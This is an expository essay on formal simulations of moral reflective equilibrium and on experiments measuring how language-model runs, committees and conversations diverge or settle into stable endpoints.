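Computer models of moral reflection avoid many of the problems of short, noisy debates, because the researcher knows every rule and can find every point at which chance enters. The models discussed here represent the search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust rules and judgments to fit each other. Nelson Goodman described this process for rules of inference in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named the method and applied it to justice. Rawls wanted people to start from "considered" judgments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as those made in circumstances suited to moral deliberation.

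Nothing in this description guarantees that people who follow the method will agree. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, traces objections to this lack of a guarantee to the early 1970s. Most critics argue that the method is too conservative, so initial differences persist. Others argue that differences can arise along the way, because the method leaves open what to revise and in what order. Some critics suspect that the method could justify almost anything.

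In 2010, the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath distinguished two questions: whether a person with a single starting point would reach a unique equilibrium, and whether people with different starting points would all reach the same one. For the sake of argument they accepted that the answer to the first is yes, but they answered no to the second. For repeated reflection runs, the first question is whether the noise floor is zero at the end, and the second is whether differences between starts disappear.

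### Adjusting theory and commitments in turn

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. An agent has a set of commitments, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles chosen from the same pool of sentences. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The agent tries to maximize a score,

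$$Z=\alpha_A A+\alpha_S S+\alpha_F F,$$

where the three weights add up to 1. *Account*, A, measures how well the theory's implications match the commitments. *Systematicity*, S, is high when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness*, F, measures how far the agent has kept its initial commitments. With n sentences in the pool, not counting negations,

$$A=1-\left(\frac{a}{n}\right)^2,\qquad S=1-\left(\frac{p-1}{m}\right)^2,\qquad F=1-\left(\frac{f}{n}\right)^2.$$

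Here a is the sum of 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply and 0.3 for every implication on which the agent has no view. The theory has p principles and m implications (including the principles themselves), and f is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed.

The agent first picks the theory with the highest score given its commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. It breaks ties at random. Freivogel illustrates the process with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

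- *Judge*: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- *Switch*: a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- *Bridge*: a bystander must not push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley and save five.
- *Principle*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

The principle implies the judge and bridge judgments and contradicts the switch judgment. The agent starts out accepting all three judgments and has no view on the principle. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the formulas give these scores for two possible theories:

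| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principle alone | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
| The three judgments as separate principles | 0.994 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.909 |

The three judgments fit the commitments better, but the agent chooses the single principle because it is simpler. It then revises its commitments. Keeping the switch judgment and adding the principle would score 0.966, while reversing the switch judgment scores 0.994, so the agent ends up believing that the bystander may not divert the trolley. No further change improves the score.

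A *full equilibrium* is a state that has the highest possible score for the given start and in which the theory implies exactly the agent's commitments. The process doesn't always find one. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the same agent adopts the three judgments as its theory and stops at a score of 0.95. The state built on the single principle would still score 0.994, but the agent can't reach it without changing its theory and commitments together, and it changes only one at a time.

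### Small differences can grow or vanish

The effect of a different start can be calculated with the same four sentences and the first set of weights. These comparisons are an illustration and not a published result. They use the distance from Freivogel's study, in which a sentence counts 2 if the agents contradict each other about it and 1 if only one of them has a view. Dividing the total by 2n gives a number between 0 and 1. The agent above is compared with two others:

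| Second agent's start | Distance at the start | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts judge and bridge, rejects switch | 0.25 | 0 |
| Accepts judge and switch, no view on bridge | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The agent who rejects the switch judgment also adopts the principle, so an open disagreement disappears. The agent with no view on the bridge has less for the principle to explain. Its best theory is the judge judgment on its own, so it drops the switch judgment, which that theory doesn't imply. The two agents began closer together but end three times as far apart as they started, although their final views don't contradict each other.

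Neither change is a perturbation in the sense used so far, because having no view on the bridge is a morally relevant difference. The model does not allow smaller changes, since distinct starts differ by at least one sentence, and rewording a sentence has no effect unless it changes which arguments are valid.

Runs from identical starts can also reach different endpoints. Beisbart and colleagues give an example with seven sentences in which two principles explain the initial commitments equally well but contradict each other. A random choice at the first step determines which principle the agent ends up with. By the distance measure above, the two endpoints are 0.71 apart, since they contradict each other on four sentences and only one of them includes a view on two more. If both choices are equally likely, half of all pairs of reruns end that far apart and the rest agree exactly.

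### Thirteen thousand random argument structures

Freivogel tested how common such outcomes are. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments, and gave each set two random starts. He counted only full equilibria because he held that poor results from an incomplete process don't count against the method. Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 could reach at least one full equilibrium.

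About 77% of those starts led to a single full equilibrium, so random tie-breaking mattered for the other 23%. The share of reruns that end at different equilibria must be lower than 23%, because two reruns may break a tie the same way.

Different starts shared an endpoint much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each start had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these pairs (27%) both starts had the same one. Random tie-breaking can't explain why the other 73% ended at different equilibria.

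Identical endpoints are a demanding standard, so Freivogel also used two weaker measures. The first is the share of pairs that are *compatible*, meaning that an agent could accept both sets of commitments without contradiction. This share rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Of the initially compatible pairs, 83% remained so, and 27% of the initially incompatible pairs became compatible. The second measure, mean similarity (1 minus the distance defined above), rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

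The rise in compatibility overstates how far the agents moved toward each other. An agent's initial commitments may contradict one another, and an inconsistent set counts as incompatible with every other set. Full equilibria are always consistent, so some pairs may have become compatible only because one agent removed a contradiction from its own views.

The gain in similarity also depends on the weights:

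| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, start to end | Mean similarity, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 0.46 to 0.57 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% to 31% | 0.53 to 0.59 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% to 30% | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 0.54 to 0.55 |

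The starting figures differ, presumably because different pairs reach full equilibria under different weights. Agreement rises most when systematicity has a high weight and faithfulness a low one. Freivogel suspects systematicity causes this, because it leaves fewer theories worth adopting. With a faithfulness weight of 0.44, the agents end up hardly more alike than they began.

### Cases met one at a time

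Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. A case is a list of five yes-or-no features, which makes 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, and it covers every case that differs from the centre in no more than the tolerated number of features. Ten agents work through the cases separately:

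1. The agent takes a case it has not yet judged. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them.
2. If there is no intuition, or if the intuition agrees with the rule, the agent judges the case by the rule.
3. If the two conflict, the agent suppresses the intuition, postpones the case, moves the rule's centre or changes its tolerance.
4. A new rule must respect every judgment the agent has already made. If no such rule fits the intuition, the agent postpones the case and drops the intuition.

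An agent considers each case at most twice, so every agent must reach an equilibrium. The question is how many different equilibria the ten agents reach.

When they started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average, which is about what chance would produce. The model has 128 possible equilibria, leaving aside those that accept or reject everything, and ten random picks from these would give 9.7 different ones on average.

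Agents that all started with the same rule did better, but they ended at more and more different equilibria as the share of cases with intuitions rose. Each conflict between an intuition and the rule forces a choice, and different choices lead to different rules. For example, suppose cases have four features and two agents share a rule that accepts YYYN and anything one feature away from it. Both have the intuition that NYYY, which is two features away, is acceptable. One agent moves its rule's centre to NYYN and the other to YYYY. Both now accept NYYY, but they disagree about 6 of the 16 possible cases.

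Baumgaertner and Lassiter then made agreement as easy as they could by giving all ten agents the same starting rule, the same tendency to use one strategy over another, the same ranking of features by importance and the same order of cases. Agents that mostly changed their rule's centre or tolerance often ended at few equilibria, while agents that chose strategies at random converged least. Even these shared conditions didn't guarantee a single equilibrium, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to have this much in common. Intuitions organized around one necessary feature, such as "acceptable only if the person consented", helped agents agree only when few cases came with intuitions.

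### Why the two studies differ

| | Freivogel | Baumgaertner and Lassiter |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent considers | All sentences and arguments at once | One case at a time |
| Earlier judgments | Open to revision | Fixed |
| Where chance enters | Ties between equally good options | Choice of strategy, and often the new rule and the order of cases |
| Final views | May leave sentences undecided | A verdict on every case |
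| Measure of agreement | Same endpoint, compatibility, similarity | Number of different equilibria among ten agents |

An agent that surveys every theory can abandon its starting point for a much better theory, and agents with different starts may find the same theory best. In the trolley example, an agent that accepted the switch judgment came to agree in this way with one that rejected it. An agent that considers cases one at a time changes its rule as little as the current case requires, without comparing all the theories, so the new rule stays close to the old one.

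Baumgaertner and Lassiter fixed past judgments so that each agent would be certain to reach an equilibrium. Once one agent has accepted a case and another has rejected it, neither can take the verdict back, so the number of cases on which they have given opposite verdicts can never fall. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge that their rules may secure equilibrium by sacrificing agreement between agents.

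The measures also make the results look more opposed than they are. In the second model, agents have a verdict on every case, so any two who don't agree completely contradict each other somewhere, and measuring compatibility would add nothing. Most of Freivogel's pairs also failed the strict standard of a shared endpoint, and he expects that more than two starts would share one even less often. However, a count of equilibria treats two nearly identical rules as different. To check for this, Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted rules as overlapping if they had the same tolerance and their centres differed in at most two of the five features. More often than not, the agents' rules still didn't overlap.

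They also warn against ranking the two models, because each represents a different kind of reflection. The first is closer to a philosopher revising a whole moral theory, and the second to someone who meets new cases over the years and sticks to past decisions, as a court does with precedent.

### From start and finish to a curve

Both studies mainly compare starting points with final states, so neither measures how D(T) changes along the way. But Beisbart and colleagues prove that every run of their model comes to rest. No revision lowers the score, a finite pool allows only finitely many states, and the treatment of ties prevents endless cycling. In the second model, a run ends after at most 64 considerations of a case. D(T) must therefore level off in both models, which rules out lasting chaos. This follows from how the researchers built the models and isn't evidence that human reflection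 settles down.

The closest available data on the path come from *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean 2024), which compares the original model with three variants. Two of the four versions search the whole set of possible theories or commitments at each step, and the other two change about one sentence at a time. According to the chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, the full-search versions often changed their commitments only once. If length is counted in revisions, the curve for such runs is one jump followed by a plateau, so it can't be used to estimate an exponential rate. The one-sentence versions took more steps, and the number of steps grew with the size of the sentence pool.

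In one of the one-sentence versions, the spread among identical reruns also seems to rise and then fall. With some weights, random tie-breaking split a run into many branches, but many of these reached the same endpoint. Freivogel and Cacean counted branches and endpoints but did not measure the distance between branches along the way, so the size of this rise is unknown.

In the second model, when agents share a starting rule, the spread of endpoints probably rises from zero as deliberation gets longer, because longer runs contain more conflicts between intuitions and rules. The rise may slow later, because accumulated judgments leave less room to change the rule. Baumgaertner and Lassiter varied the share of cases with intuitions and let every run finish, rather than stopping some early. When agents start with different rules, the number of equilibria is a poor measure of how the spread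 changes, because it starts near its maximum of ten.

Freivogel's gain in similarity is also weak evidence about runs that start almost alike. His pairs began with a mean distance of 0.54, and the gain was somewhat larger for pairs that began further apart. Identical starts can't become more similar, and random tie-breaking can separate them. As with the noisy attractor discussed earlier, the same process can bring distant starts together while moving very close ones apart.

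The weight on faithfulness affects these two kinds of spread in opposite ways. In Freivogel's study, lowering it from 0.25 to 0.10 with systematicity held at 0.20 raised the share of different starts with the same endpoint from 24% to 31%. But when a single start has several equally good endpoints, Freivogel and Cacean found that these lie further apart if the faithfulness weight is low. At a low weight, chance therefore has more effect on where an agent ends up.

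Two of the versions use linear instead of squared penalties, and in these the outcome can depend entirely on which weight is larger. According to the assessment's *Summary*, if faithfulness has more weight than account, the highest-scoring states keep every initial commitment. Two agents that start out contradicting each other about a sentence will then still contradict each other at the end. If account has more weight, the theory and commitments fit exactly, and the disagreement may disappear. Freivogel and Cacean found no version that was best overall, and their pools had only six to nine sentences, not counting negations. They see no solid basis for extending their results to larger pools. A published reconstruction of one article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, which allow about 850 billion possible sets of commitments.

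### Several equilibria without "anything goes"

Freivogel accepts that reflection may have several justified endpoints but denies that it can therefore justify anything. To test this, he ran the model on 30 argument structures from every possible start, 2,186 in each. In a typical structure, 870 starts reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. A few attractors have large basins, so the method rules out most combinations of views.

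The method rules out far fewer individual opinions. In all 30 structures, every sentence appeared in some equilibrium and its negation appeared in another. The scoring formula makes this almost inevitable. Suppose an agent starts with one sentence and exactly the sentences that follow from it. If the agent takes that sentence as its theory, account, systematicity and faithfulness all reach their maximum of 1, so it has no reason to change anything. Any sentence that doesn't contradict itself can be defended this way, which supports the critics who say the method preserves its starting points.

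Freivogel replies that equilibria differ because agents differ in their situations, meaning their initial commitments, background arguments and weights. Only 8 of the 30,879 individual starts led to several equilibria that together contained every sentence and its negation. He concludes that a person should claim to be justified relative to a situation. This answers the charge that the method justifies anything for anyone, but it offers little help to two people trying to decide which of their starting points is better.

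People who start from different moral views may not need to agree about everything. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse 2024) adapts the model to study Rawls's hope that citizens with different moral doctrines could each find good reasons for the same conception of political justice. Rawls assumed that each doctrine would have to support the shared conception, not merely be consistent with it. Lohse's simulations fit this assumption, although he regards them as a benchmark because they are so idealized. People's endpoints could therefore be close on the questions they have to settle together even if their overall moral outlooks are far apart.

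Freivogel also expects people to re-examine their own equilibria when they discover that others have reached very different ones. The agents in his model never interact, and neither do those in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement largely because their members influence one another. Freivogel leaves open whether such interaction would produce consensus or polarization.

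## Do language models that start almost alike drift apart?

Unlike the agents in these formal models, the members of a language-model committee exchange arguments, which might shrink small differences or enlarge them. In the experiments so far, runs that start almost alike usually end up using different words. Their conclusions differ less often, and nobody has shown that the gap between conclusions grows exponentially.

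### Committees that debate policy

Shimao and colleagues had committees debate 12 policy scenarios, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and choose among three options in each. The clearest evidence comes from the deterministic half of the study, in which reruns were identical and only the wording of the scenario varied. Debates that started from the 20 different wordings moved apart over the rounds, whether or not the agents had roles such as chairing the debate or looking after welfare. The slope of log D(T) was positive in nearly every scenario. In one health scenario, rephrasing alone was enough to separate the debates, and so was changing only the formatting.

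The final decisions often differed too. Shimao and colleagues define *fragility* as the share of the 20 versions that do not end in the most common decision. A fragility of 0.60 means that the most common decision appears in only 8 of the 20 versions, about what picking options at random would produce.

The other half of the study repeated identical prompts on commercial models at temperature 0. Some committees ran on a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, and others mixed models from four companies. For the same health scenario, the fitted slopes imply the following growth:

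| Committee | Slope per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 | Rounds to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5-fold | 31 |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | 2.5-fold | 13 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0-fold | 7 |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | 2.4-fold | 13 |

The prompts were identical, so these slopes show how the noise floor rises, not how the effect of a rewording grows. Assigning roles more than doubled the slope in the single-model committee but nearly halved it in the mixed one. Across the 12 scenarios, the single-model committee without roles usually had the lowest slope.

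The spread grows so slowly that the shape of its growth is hard to identify. At the lowest slope, the spread would take longer to double than the debate lasts. Between rounds 3 and 20, an exponential curve with that slope stays within 2% of a straight line between the same endpoints, a difference too small to detect with 20 runs. The higher slopes don't show that the growth is exponential either, since random drift would give a slope of 0.051 over the same rounds and sudden jumps could give 0.092. Shimao and colleagues don't claim that they have proved chaos or that all such committees are unstable.

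### A rewording that acts in every round

Another reason for caution about the deterministic result is that every agent receives the scenario text again in every round. Rewording the scenario therefore makes the agents' inputs differ throughout the debate, not only at the start, and this lasting difference can push runs apart even if the debate itself pulls them together.

In an invented example, two committees are given different wordings. In each round, one wording adds 0.02 more than the other to the weight on some option, while debate removes a fifth of the gap between the committees. The gap is 0.02 after one round, 0.05 after three and 0.10 after twenty. A line fitted to the logarithm of the gap over rounds 3 to 20 has a slope of 0.032, although the exponent of the process is ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22. The gap grows because each wording has its own attractor, and the two attractors lie 0.10 apart.

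Whatever the mechanism, the finding matters to anyone who relies on a committee's advice, because a formatting change can alter that advice. But the claim that small initial differences grow by themselves needs a different test, such as one in which the agents see the reworded version in round 1 and the standard version afterwards.

### Does the exchange of arguments cause the separation?

Shimao and colleagues also had the agents judge each scenario once without hearing one another. Fragility was often lower than after a full debate, especially in some of the scenarios where debate had made it high. The wording therefore makes some difference from the outset, and debate usually increases that difference.

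This effectively compares two points on the curve, one at almost no deliberation and one at 20 rounds. But the conditions differ in more than length, because the agents in the short one never interact. The study has no condition in which an agent reasons alone for as long as a whole debate, which would show how much of the increase comes from length.

Two changes to the debate suggest that interaction contributes to the drift. Each agent normally saw the last 15 arguments, or three rounds' worth. When Shimao and colleagues cut this to three arguments, the slope fell in all four scenarios they tested. Cutting it to one lowered the slope in both scenarios tested. They infer that small differences grow partly because agents keep reusing old arguments. Removing the instructions for the chair, whose job was to pull the discussion together, also lowered the estimated slope in all five scenarios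 tested, though the effect was clear in only two. Perhaps the chair's summaries also pass on any accidental differences they contain.

A much larger experiment isolates feedback better, although it is about songs. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. In some "worlds" each agent saw how many recommendations every song already had, while in another the agents saw no counts. For each of 13 models, they ran eight parallel worlds of 720 agents with visible counts and the songs in random order, and eight more with visible counts and the most recommended songs listed first. All the worlds began with counts of zero.

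Their measure of unpredictability resembles D(T). It is the difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Without visible counts it was close to zero, because random differences average out over 720 independent choices. With visible counts it was far higher in every model. In all 13 models, when the most recommended songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the world without counts did. So early accidents can have lasting effects when later participants see and follow them. The agents didn't exchange reasons, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether early accidents would last in moral reflection, where a better argument may replace a worse one.

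### Words separate in jumps

*Chaos in reason* studied a single small reasoning model instead of a committee, which makes it easier to see what happens inside a run. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and always chose the most probable next word fragment. Each pair of runs began with a tiny random difference in the numbers that represent the prompt. About 90% of pairs followed the pattern described earlier, in which the difference stays hidden until one word fragment changes and the runs jump apart. The hidden difference sometimes shrank before the jump, which gave a negative finite-time exponent.

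An exponential curve generally fitted these distances poorly, so the study also records the *first-divergence time*, the number of word fragments a pair generates before its two outputs differ. This time varied widely between pairs. The pairs separated more smoothly when compared by the meaning of whole sentences instead of by hidden states, because changing one word affects a sentence's meaning less than it affects the state that produces the next word.

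They also limited how far back the model could read. With a window of one fragment, no difference could spread. With slightly longer windows, the runs diverged almost at once. At intermediate lengths, the runs never diverged, because they were still producing identical text when the perturbed prompt passed out of view, which left no difference between them. The runs diverged consistently, after a delay, only when the window was long enough to keep the prompt in view. Here too, the perturbation had an effect because it stayed in view, as the reworded scenario does in the committee debates.

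*Chaos in reason* interprets the jumps and the complex patterns in the hidden states as signs of chaos. The model is clearly sensitive to small differences, but the jumps alone don't establish chaos. In lasting chaos, small differences keep growing wherever they arise. The jumps show that one small difference can change a word, after which the model continues a different text. The two continuations could then reach different conclusions or express the same one in other words.

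Near-ties between words explain when the jumps occur. The internal shifts in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* changed a committee's text at near-ties but never where one candidate word was far ahead. Across all sizes, shifts at near-ties changed the text 11.8% of the time, but more than half of these changes came from the largest shifts, which were as big as the internal state itself. Without the two largest sizes, the rate was 3.7%. A further test varied the direction of the shift at the same points in the text. Shifts that narrowed the gap between the top two candidates changed the text 43% of the time, and shifts that widened it did so 2.5% of the time. The contrast between near-ties and clear choices also appeared in five other policy scenarios, in a smaller model, and when the researchers excluded punctuation and words without content.

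Rounding differences can change which token a language model picks when its top two candidates are almost equal. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs of the same model at different numerical precisions and finds that the texts diverge at these near-ties. Models trained to reason at length produced identical outputs 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same size. The paper's proposed explanation is that longer reasoning contains more uncertain steps, and the texts can diverge at each one.

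Near-ties could therefore produce the jump process described earlier, with words in place of rounds. If each word has a small probability p of being a near-tie that the perturbation tips, the share of pairs that have separated after n words is

$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With p = 0.002, this is 18% after 100 words, 63% after 500 and 98% after 2,000. The curve rises quickly at first and then levels off.

The text can also look regular while the model's internal state is unstable. In one run of the continuous feedback loops that Jones studied, the most probable word fragments repeated a seven-step cycle while the internal state was chaotic, with an exponent of 0.091 per step.

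### From a changed word to a changed conclusion

*Low-Margin Branch Points* followed 15 of the changed texts to the end of the committee's 20 rounds. The debates had been identical up to the change, and the researchers intervened only once, so this tests a one-off difference more cleanly than a rewording that the agents reread. The wording then differed in all 15 debates, but only four reached a different preference or decision, and three of these ended in a different final decision. The other agents can ignore or repair a changed phrase, and preferences that differ for a few rounds can converge again.

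The researchers chose these 15 cases because the text had changed, so 4 in 15 is not an estimate of how often a random disturbance alters a committee's view. They also didn't run the same test on a single agent, so the result can't show whether a committee amplifies a changed word more than a single agent would.

Coding agents show a similar gap between text and outcome on a much larger scale. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. Runs with identical starts often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then tried different solutions. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent this.

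Their results still agreed more often than such early divergence might suggest. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time and never solve 47.1%, so about 63% would have the same result in all five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the figure would be about 13%. The task evidently constrains a run's result, even when it doesn't constrain the steps that lead there. Pass or fail is a coarse measure, though, since two failed runs may have failed in quite different ways.

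Larger patterns of behaviour may also separate more gradually than words do. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines how agents from 11 model families depart from the sequence of tools that successful runs tend to use. It attributes failures to gradual, cumulative drift more than to single early mistakes. The text could still change in jumps, because many small jumps can add up to a slow change of strategy. Similarly, the sentence-level curves in *Chaos in reason* were smoother than the word-level ones. A study of moral reflection might therefore find sudden separation if it compared wording, but drift if it compared principles.

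### Does longer reasoning scatter the answers?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached length differently. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. When distances are squared, variance measures much the same thing as endpoint spread. The paper's main measure, *error-incoherence*, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

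They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When they sorted questions by how long the models reasoned, error-incoherence rose with length. That comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because hard questions take longer and produce more mistakes. They also divided the runs on each science question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

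Even so, the researchers didn't choose which runs would be long. A run that wavers between two answers will tend to be both long and unpredictable, so the wavering could explain both. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests instead that the nature of the question may allow a long chain of reasoning to make more answers plausible than a short one can. That would be an objection to conclusions about the models, but it would also be a reason to expect endpoint spread to increase with length. Moral questions seem especially likely to have this property, since a short argument may support only the obvious verdict, while a long one can bring in considerations on any side.

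Hägele and colleagues came closest to setting the length themselves when they gave the models larger reasoning budgets. Error-incoherence then fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself. By contrast, runs that happened to be long were less consistent in their errors. This effect was much larger than that of the budget, but it is also the one that wavering could explain.

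The ratio is flawed because it can give equally consistent sets of answers very different scores. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, used the original code to score invented sets of nine answers. Eight correct answers and one wrong one gave an error-incoherence of 1.000, while one correct answer and eight identical wrong ones gave 0.125. The researchers also re-examined data on models of different sizes. From the smallest model to the largest, the ratio rose in two of three model families, while four ordinary measures of inconsistency, including how often two answers to the same question disagree, fell in all three.

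Graham and colleagues re-examined the effect of size, not length. The flaw probably doesn't explain the result on length, though. It raises the ratio when a model is more accurate, but the models were less accurate on questions where they reasoned for longer. Within each question, accuracy hardly differed between long and short runs.

The safety questions are the closest comparison to moral reflection. Some ask a model how it would respond to being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues made an open-ended version by removing the answer options. They converted each final answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the variance of these lists, which rose with reasoning length in most sets of questions. This measure doesn't depend on a correct answer, so it avoids the flaw that Graham and colleagues identified. But it compares different questions, and a model may think longest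 about those on which it was least settled before it started.

In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They started each model from 4,096 places and tracked its error at each step. Variance made up a growing share of the remaining error as the steps accumulated. That share can grow even while the runs' spread shrinks, if their average approaches the right point faster than the spread shrinks. Models that imitate a search for a single point can therefore become more "incoherent" in this sense while their runs draw closer together.

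### How far the results apply to moral reflection

Policy debates have moral content, since choosing how to pay for health care or where to limit speech means ranking values, and nobody can check the answer the way they can check a program. But the committees chose among three fixed options, while someone reflecting on a moral question may reject them all or decide that the question was badly put. A committee also has to reach a decision, which a person thinking alone may postpone.

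Runs can give different answers even if reflection is stable. Graham and colleagues point out that a question may be ambiguous, so that different runs interpret it differently, or that a model may be indifferent but have to pick something. They cite an experiment on whose lives to save, in which GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison when it was offered one. Agents in the committees can show indifference by dividing their weights equally, but the committees' final decisions can't show it. High fragility could therefore come from committees that found two options equally good.

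To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions, such as whether one may keep the cash from a lost wallet and post the rest back. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency. On harder material, consistency depends on the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, altered the wording, viewpoint and persuasive cues of 2,939 real dilemmas from an online forum, and found that verdicts changed most readily where the model blamed nobody. Both studies concern single answers, so they describe the beginning of the curve, and they suggest that the spread starts near zero on clear questions and higher on balanced ones.

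Rewording a question may also affect the answers less than chance does. In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 mostly factual questions, each under three framings. When a model's answers varied appreciably, they varied several times as much within one framing as between framings. If moral questions behave similarly, most of the spread in an ordinary experiment would be random variation between runs of the same prompt.

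The main experiments on separation used small models. The deterministic committees ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, and running a small model on one's own machine is still the cheapest way to get exact reruns. It is unclear how stronger models would change the results. In the song experiment, unpredictability relative to the world without feedback fell as models' scores on a general capability index rose, and models trained to reason were about half as unpredictable as the others. But in the precision study, reasoning models' texts diverged more than those of other models. Stronger models may well vary more in how they argue and less in what they conclude, but nobody has tested this on moral questions.

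Twenty rounds is also too few to show whether a curve still rising at round 20 would keep rising, level off or turn down, and some longer model conversations do settle. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that the state of a model generating text is everything written so far, which grows with every word, so a run never returns to an earlier state. An exponent measured over rounds 3 to 20 may therefore not approach a fixed value even over a longer run, because a committee in round 200 would be responding to a much longer record than in round 20.

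## Do long model conversations settle into stable endpoints?

Some long model conversations do settle, at least in wording and manner. When two copies of a language model talk for long enough, they tend to fall into habits that differ from model to model, such as praising each other or commenting on their own conversation. There is much less evidence that their moral views settle. Where views do settle, training or agreeableness could explain it just as well as good reasons.

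### Each model's usual endpoint

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty, animal testing and medical aid in dying, but also binge-watching and school uniforms. In *self-play*, two copies of one model debated each other, one supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. Seven models did this for 20 turns and an eighth, Claude Opus, for ten. Ko and Geiping converted each message into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers meant to represent its meaning. They then subtracted the average for the topic so that messages wouldn't differ merely because they were about different topics.

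The models' trajectories started together and moved apart, and each model's final messages tended to fall in a separate region. This also happened when both copies of a model had the neutral role of discussant, so the instruction to disagree doesn't explain it. Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, and the repeats also ended in similar regions, although the evidence for this is a plot and not a measured distance.

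They measured how distinct each region is with a *basin separation score*. Let $s_{A,j}$ be model A's endpoint on topic j, $\mu_A$ the average of its n endpoints, and $d^2(A,B)$ the mean squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The model's own spread, W(A), and its score, S(A), are

$$W(A)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\lVert s_{A,j}-\mu_A\rVert^2,\qquad S(A)=\frac{\min_{B\neq A}d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}.$$

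The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping interpret a score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its nearest neighbour's. But no model could have scored below 1, because the mean squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of both sets:

$$d^2(A,B)=W(A)+W(B)+\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2 .$$

Two models whose endpoints had the same centre and the same spread would score 2. If one model's endpoints are widely scattered and the other's are tightly clustered, the pair can score less than 2 even if their centres differ. The distance between the centres is more informative, and readers can calculate it from the published scores and spreads.

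| Model | Separation score | Own spread | Squared distance to nearest model's centre | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
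| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 1.51 |

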